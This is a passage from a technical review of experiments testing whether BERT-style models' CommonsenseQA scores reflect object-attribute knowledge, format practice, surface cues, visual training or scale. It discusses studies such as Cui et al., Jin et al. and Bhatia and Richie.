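The full results support the idea only weakly. Over all 12 kinds, accuracy before training correlates at −0.68 with accuracy on CommonsenseQA afterwards, so it was generally more useful to train on the kinds the model started out bad at. But this depends heavily on the lexical and creation questions. Without them, the correlation is −0.21. Utility was the most useful kind even though the model already did fairly well on it.

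The "quality" questions are also a poor match for attributes of objects, because many of them come from ATOMIC and are about how other people would see a person who did something. Their benefit is therefore weak evidence about whether RoBERTa lacked information on objects, such as the colour of lemons.

### What CommonsenseQA asks

CommonsenseQA builds its questions from ConceptNet. Each set of questions starts with a concept such as *bird* and three others that the graph links to it by the same relation, such as *cage*, *windowsill* and *countryside*. Crowd workers wrote a question about birds that only one of the three answers fits. They then added two more wrong answers, another concept that the graph links to *bird* by the same relation and one they made up themselves. A model that had memorised the graph could at most rule out the made-up answer, and guessing among the other four would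 score 25%. Overlap between the graph and the benchmark therefore can't by itself explain scores above 60%.

Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks*, counted the relations behind 1,147 of the questions. Half of these questions (574) concern where things are, and 162 concern causes. Only 4.4% come from "has property" (20), "part of" (22) or "has a" (9) links. Perfect information about the properties and parts of objects might therefore raise a model's score on this benchmark by a couple of points.

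The same count casts doubt on the explanation for utility's large gain. A rise of 22.4 points on the benchmark's development set of 1,221 questions means about 270 more correct answers. At most 121 of the questions in Cui and colleagues' count are about what something is capable of or used for, and the model would have got some of those right anyway. Much of the gain must have come from questions about other relations, so training on facts about uses taught the model something more general.

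### Practice with the question format

One possible explanation for the gains is practice at choosing between answers. Training on 304 questions about creation, repeated five times, raised accuracy by five points, as much as training on 107,861 lexical questions did. A few hundred facts about what creates what can't have filled many gaps in the model's knowledge, so most of those five points probably came from practice. It is less clear how much practice contributed to the larger gains. The lexical questions were easy for the model, which limited how much it could gain from them through either practice or new knowledge.

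Peng and Decker (2026), in *What Survives a Loop?*, came closer to separating the effect of practice from that of knowledge. They fine-tuned small models on 8,500 CommonsenseQA questions, either directly or after one of three preparatory stages. In the first, the model continued its usual word-prediction training on definitions of concepts and example sentences. In the second, it answered about 25,700 five-way questions generated from a graph, such as "What can a bird do?" The third combined both. The table shows accuracy on 1,241 held-out questions for five released models.

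| Model | No preparation (%) | Definitions (%) | Graph questions (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (smaller version) | 50.1 | 50.7 | 52.8 | 53.2 |
| RoBERTa (smaller version) | 60.7 | 60.8 | 63.3 | 63.6 |
| DeBERTa (smaller version) | 61.9 | 62.3 | 63.9 | 62.9 |
| GPT-2 | 31.8 | 43.4 | 49.8 | 50.5 |
| OPT-125M | 49.3 | 49.4 | 52.4 | 51.9 |

For BERT, training on text about the concepts added seven correct answers, and training on graph questions added 33. Graph questions helped all 14 models in the study, including eight that Peng and Decker trained themselves, so we can be fairly confident that these questions help, even though each result comes from a single run. Peng and Decker note that the pattern fits the idea that models benefit from practicing the same five-way choice.

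The comparison still doesn't separate the effect of facts from that of practice with the format, because the graph questions provide both. They also train the output layer that scores the answers, which the definitions don't. The definitions may also have had an advantage, since some versions covered terms from the held-out questions. A third training set, with questions about invented objects in the same format and no usable facts, would measure the effect of practice alone. Definitions alone added more than 11 points for GPT-2, which scored only 12 points above chance without preparation, so practice with the format was not the only thing that helped.

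### Surface cues

Models can also score higher by using surface cues, which are wording patterns that happen to correlate with the right answer. For instance, if the right answers in a dataset tend to share words with the question, a model can learn to pick them without using world knowledge. Fine-tuning makes this more likely because it reinforces any pattern that works on the training questions.

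Cui and colleagues tested whether BERT relies on the link between an answer, such as *countryside*, and the concept that the question is about, such as *bird*. Each layer of BERT has 12 attention heads, each of which computes how much weight every token gives to every other token. The researchers measured the weight from each answer to the concept. In the fine-tuned model's last layer, the answer with the largest weight was the model's choice in 46% of cases, averaged over the heads, compared with 20% by chance. Accuracy also fell faster when they switched off heads starting with those that scored best on this kind of measure.

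They also showed that a model would fail if it only counted which words occur together. The candidate that appeared most often with the question's concept in a million Wikipedia documents was the right answer in only 18.2% of cases, slightly below chance.

Cui and colleagues conclude that BERT does use relevant knowledge. Their evidence shows that related concepts influence its choice of answer, but not that BERT has the particular fact needed to choose correctly. Four of the five answers are linked to the concept by design, so relatedness alone cannot distinguish them. Word counts are also only one of many possible surface cues.

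The score also depended on how much of BERT they fine-tuned. BERT answered 58.6% of the questions correctly when they trained all its weights and 39.2% when they trained only the output layer. BERT can't have learned most of the tested facts from the training questions, since only about 16% of the test's pairs of answer and concept also occur in them. Most of the 19-point difference therefore probably comes from better use of information BERT already had, or from surface cues that the word counts missed.

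### Captions and photographs

Knowledge graphs contain only facts that someone has stated, so they can have the same gaps as ordinary text. Photographs can show visual attributes that nobody has stated. Jin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Visual Knowledge in Language Tasks*, continued training the smaller BERT on 250,000 captioned photographs of everyday scenes. They then fine-tuned it on five tasks that might require visual or physical knowledge, including CommonsenseQA and PIQA, which asks about practical ways of doing things with objects.

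In one version, BERT used only the captions and practised filling in masked words, as in its original training. Another version also used the photographs, through contrastive learning. An image network turns photograph *i* into a vector **v**<sub>*i*</sub>, BERT turns its caption into a vector **t**<sub>*i*</sub>, and training minimises

−log [ e<sup>sim(**v**<sub>*i*</sub>, **t**<sub>*i*</sub>)/τ</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> e<sup>sim(**v**<sub>*i*</sub>, **t**<sub>*j*</sub>)/τ</sup> ]

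Here sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over all captions in a batch. The loss is small when the photograph's vector is closer to its own caption's vector than to the others, so BERT's vectors have to reflect what distinguishes one scene from another. A second term does the same for picking the right photograph for a caption. In the most successful version, the researchers also changed single words in the captions to create wrong captions that were harder to rule out and additional right ones.

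| Further training | Five tasks, all examples (%) | Five tasks, 64 examples (%) | CommonsenseQA, all examples (%) | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9 | 46.1 | 53.2 | 82.3 |
| Captions, masked words | 60.6 | 47.0 | 52.6 | 81.0 |
| Captions, contrastive | 60.1 | 47.8 | 49.0 | 79.9 |
| Captions and photographs, contrastive with changed words | 60.1 | 48.4 | 50.9 | 81.6 |

With all the training examples, the best average score was only 0.7 points above plain BERT's, and it came from captions without photographs. Scores fell slightly on CommonsenseQA and on GLUE, which tests general language understanding. The photographs helped more when BERT had only 64 training examples per task, raising the average by 2.3 points. Jin and colleagues take this to mean that visual training gives a model a better starting point.

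As a control, they also trained BERT on 250,000 sentences from sources other than captions. On PIQA, masked-word training on general statements about the world gave 64.9%, compared with 63.8% for captions and 62.5% for plain BERT. On a set of riddles, contrastive training on text from novels gave 41.2%, the same as captions and 2.3 points above plain BERT. At least some of the improvement therefore did not come from visual content.

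The results include no test of attributes. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on text about images named colours and shapes much better than ordinary BERT, so captions may well have improved BERT's visual information here too. If so, the improvement raised benchmark scores very little.

### Training on the norms

The most direct remedy is to train BERT on the attribute lists. Bhatia and Richie (2024), in *Transformer Networks of Human Conceptual Knowledge*, fine-tuned the smaller BERT to judge whether sentences such as "cat has fur" are true. They took the true sentences from the McRae and CSLB norms and from a study in which people listed members of categories. Sentences that more participants had produced appeared more often in the training data. For each true sentence they made a false one, usually by swapping in another object ("tractor has fur") and sometimes by reversing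 it ("fur has cat").

They then tested the model on material that they had left out of its training. Guessing would score 50%.

| Left out of training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Some of the sentences | 93 |
| Some of the objects | 86 |
| Some of the attributes | 87 |
| Some objects and some attributes | 88 |
| Whole categories, such as birds or fruits | 78 |

Two controls help to explain these scores. The first was a version of BERT that kept its input vectors but lost the rest of its pretraining. It did fairly well on new sentences but much worse on new categories, where it was no better than comparing GloVe vectors. The second was a logistic regression on the last-layer [CLS] vector of a BERT without fine-tuning, much like Da and Kasai's probes but with one classifier for all attributes. It also did clearly worse than the full model. Pretraining and fine-tuning therefore both contributed,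 and Bhatia and Richie suggest that fine-tuning teaches BERT to apply what it learned in pretraining.

*ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly* (2021) similarly found that the properties of nouns were hard to retrieve from BERT by filling in blanks, but that BERT could use this information in a classification task after training on examples. If that is right, a low score without fine-tuning partly reflects how hard the information is to retrieve. However, *Modelling Commonsense Properties using Pre-Trained Bi-Encoders* (2022) points out that only tests without fine-tuning are sure to measure what the model learned in pretraining.

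Bhatia and Richie's accuracies are probably somewhat too high. For CSLB, they used the participants' 26,075 original wordings rather than the 5,926 distinct attributes into which the CSLB team had merged them. An attribute left out of training could therefore have a near-synonym in the training data, as with "has fur" and "is fluffy". Most of the false sentences also pair an attribute with a random object, which makes them easy to reject. Missing labels, by contrast, lower the measured accuracies.

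The model was slightly more accurate on new sentences about functional and taxonomic attributes than on those about perceptual and encyclopedic ones. Direct training on thousands of perceptual attributes therefore didn't entirely remove the weakness. Bhatia and Richie suggest that language contains less information about such attributes. They also compared the model with the results of 25 psychology experiments but didn't test it on a commonsense benchmark, so it is unknown whether better attribute judgments would have helped BERT with questions about juicers.

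### Scale without targeting

Peng and Decker's results also allow a comparison with training on more text. BERT and RoBERTa have nearly the same design, and their smaller versions have 110 and 125 million parameters. But RoBERTa's developers trained it on about 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16, and on about fifty times as many tokens, counting repeats. Without any preparation, RoBERTa scored 10.6 points higher than BERT on CommonsenseQA. The best preparation with definitions and graph questions raised BERT's score by 3.1 points. The two models also differ in some details of their training, but RoBERTa's developers did not choose the extra text to fill gaps in its knowledge of objects.

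Larger models have also been more accurate about object attributes. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the largest version of GPT-3 named the typical colours of objects far more accurately than the smallest, though neither was trained specifically on colour.

CommonsenseQA was still used as a test in November 2026, when Peng and Decker reported scores of up to 63.9% on their held-out questions. All their models had fewer than 140 million parameters. PaLM, from 2022, is about four thousand times as large, so these scores for small models don't indicate how well the strongest systems of 2026 would perform.
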